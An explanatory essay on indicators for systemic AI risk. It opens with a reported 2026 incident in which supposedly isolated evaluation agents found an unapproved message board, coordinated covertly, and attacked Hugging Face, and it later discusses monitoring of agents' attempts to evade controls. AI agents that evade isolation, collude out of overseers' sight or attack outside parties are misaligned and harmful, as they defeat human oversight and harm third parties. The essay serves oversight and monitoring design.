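In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives counts that can be compared with the usual totals. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to join the attack.

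These numbers are tiny compared with any broad count of agents. The 700 participants equal 0.0014% of the 50 million agents that organisations had registered on Microsoft's platform by November, and about 2% of the 30,000 running at one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Those counts use different definitions, but no plausible adjustment would make 700 agents noticeable in a global total. They would not have stood out in token counts either. If each of the 1,200 had processed a billion tokens (an invented figure), their total would have been 0.04% of what Google processed in a month.

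Coordination and permissions mattered more than volume. The agents were meant to be isolated, but their ordinary permissions let them reach a shared internal service, which they could use to contact each other. METR found that they achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to it. If the same 1,200 agents had been unable to communicate, they might have used a similar number of tokens, but they would have had no joint project.

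A count of messages between supposedly isolated agents would have been a much better warning than the number of agents. The count should have been zero, so anyone tracking it could have seen that something had changed without needing a trend or comparison. Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages.

This incident shows that a small group can matter a great deal, but a single case doesn't establish how often such groups form. METR notes that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had too much data to analyze without delegating much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Many of the agents on the board had also been given impossible tasks by accident, so they had an unusual reason to look for a way to cheat.

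### Rare events at scale

The total still matters, because every additional run is another chance for something rare to happen. It took only one of OpenAI's agents to start the message board, and with tens of thousands of agents, even an unlikely step had many chances to occur.

If each run has a probability p of causing a certain kind of incident, the expected number of incidents in n runs is n × p. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is

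1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The table assumes that p is one in a million.

| Runs per day | Expected incidents per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 365 | Almost 100% |

Most companies would never see a one-in-a-million incident in a small trial, but at a million runs a day it would happen about once a day. If use grew tenfold, developers would have to cut the incident rate per run to a tenth to keep the number of incidents constant. This is a strong reason to keep measuring totals, even though they can't be used to predict which run will go wrong.

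*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that average error rates mostly reflect frequent, easy cases and hide rare, severe failures. For example, if agents complete a million tasks a month, minor errors might fall from 20,000 to 10,000 while severe failures rise from two to 20. The overall error rate would halve, from 2% to 1%, even though severe failures had become ten times as common. The paper therefore recommends tracking variation within each category alongside the average, and ranking failures by severity.

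Relations between agents also affect how risk grows with scale. Among 1,200 agents that can all communicate, there are

1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400

possible pairs. With ten times as many agents, there are 100 times as many pairs. If developers instead keep the agents in separate groups of 12, there are only 6,600 possible pairs, and ten times as many agents produce ten times as many. Most pairs would never interact, so these figures are upper limits and not forecasts of incidents. But they show why the same growth can be much riskier in one system than in another. If dangerous coordination depends on agents finding each other, separating them both lowers the risk and slows its growth.

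### Published proposals

Several recent works propose sets of indicators that go beyond totals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* has the most detailed set, with 14 metrics for research inside AI companies. Its central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it, for instance by taking over part of the reviewing. It would be worrying, for example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-written work.

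The other proposals would measure activity outside AI companies. For agents that make payments, *How are AI agents used?* suggests tracking their share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, correlations in their behaviour, and signs of stress in payment systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes monitoring networks of agents in real time, including who interacts with whom, which agents others depend on and how computing is distributed.

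| Proposal | Scope | What it would track | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | Research at AI companies | Extent of automation, speed of progress, oversight | Leaves out use by customers |
| *How are AI agents used?* | Payments by agents | Share of transactions, concentration, correlation, stress | Covers one sector |
| Financial Stability Board | Financial firms | Dependence on suppliers, concentration, ease of replacement, correlation | Authorities define AI differently |
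| *Distributional AGI Safety* | Networks of agents | Interactions, dependencies, computing, concentration of power | Requires live access to agents' activity |
| Sarma and colleagues | National strategy | Reasoning, research automation, economic effects, investment, security-related abilities | Mostly about capability, not deployment |

*The Agentic Economy* avoids combining such indicators into a single index of systemic change because an index could hide differences between areas such as investment, adoption and energy. The objection is even stronger for oversight and concentration. If human review fell sharply while the market became less concentrated, the two changes could cancel out in the index, although both would matter.

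It is also hard to say which indicator values should cause concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises this objection to the 14 metrics. It adds that defect rates are lagging indicators, since reviewers find a defect only after the work is done. It also says that Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research without saying what level would lead it to limit that role. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners set triggers for revisiting their assumptions, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. This seems reasonable for indicators whose meaning is still uncertain, though a reassessment may be too slow for an attack that lasts a few days.

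Publishing a threshold also lets people aim to stay just below it. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes metrics that are hidden and keep changing, similar to the methods of financial auditors. But a metric that keeps changing can't show a long-run trend, and outsiders can't check a hidden one. An agency could avoid much of this conflict by publishing a stable set of statistics and keeping secret only the conditions that lead to an inspection.

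### A minimal set

The following seven indicators would cover the scale of use and the relations in the definition of systemic change. Each is similar to a measure in the published proposals or to data that companies already hold.

| Indicator | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Inference computing, split between customers and internal use | Growth, and a move of AI work into AI companies |
| Requests and tokens for each kind of task | A shift between chat, agents and other uses |
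| Agents' share of important actions in a sector, such as payments | Whether agents are replacing people as the ones who act |
| Share of those actions that agents can take without approval | A loss of human oversight |
| Concentration by model and by cloud company | Dependence on the same suppliers |
| Share of agents' actions that fall in the busiest minute | Agents acting at the same time |
| Attempts by agents to evade controls, with the share of test attempts that monitors catch | Failures of oversight |

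In the insurance example, the first two indicators would stay the same. But agents' share of payments and the share without approval would both rise from zero to 100%, and the HHI for models would rise from 100 to 10,000. In the July incident, only the last indicator would have changed noticeably.

The last indicator needs both of its parts, because better monitoring raises the number of attempts that a company detects. Suppose a company detects 20 attempts in one year and 30 in the next, and its monitors catch 50% of planted test attempts in the first year and 90% in the second. Dividing detections by the catch rate gives an estimate of 40 real attempts in the first year and about 33 in the second, so attempts probably fell even though detections rose by half. This assumes that monitors catch real attempts as often as planted ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that agents instructed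 to misbehave may act differently from agents that do so unprompted, so the real number could be considerably higher.
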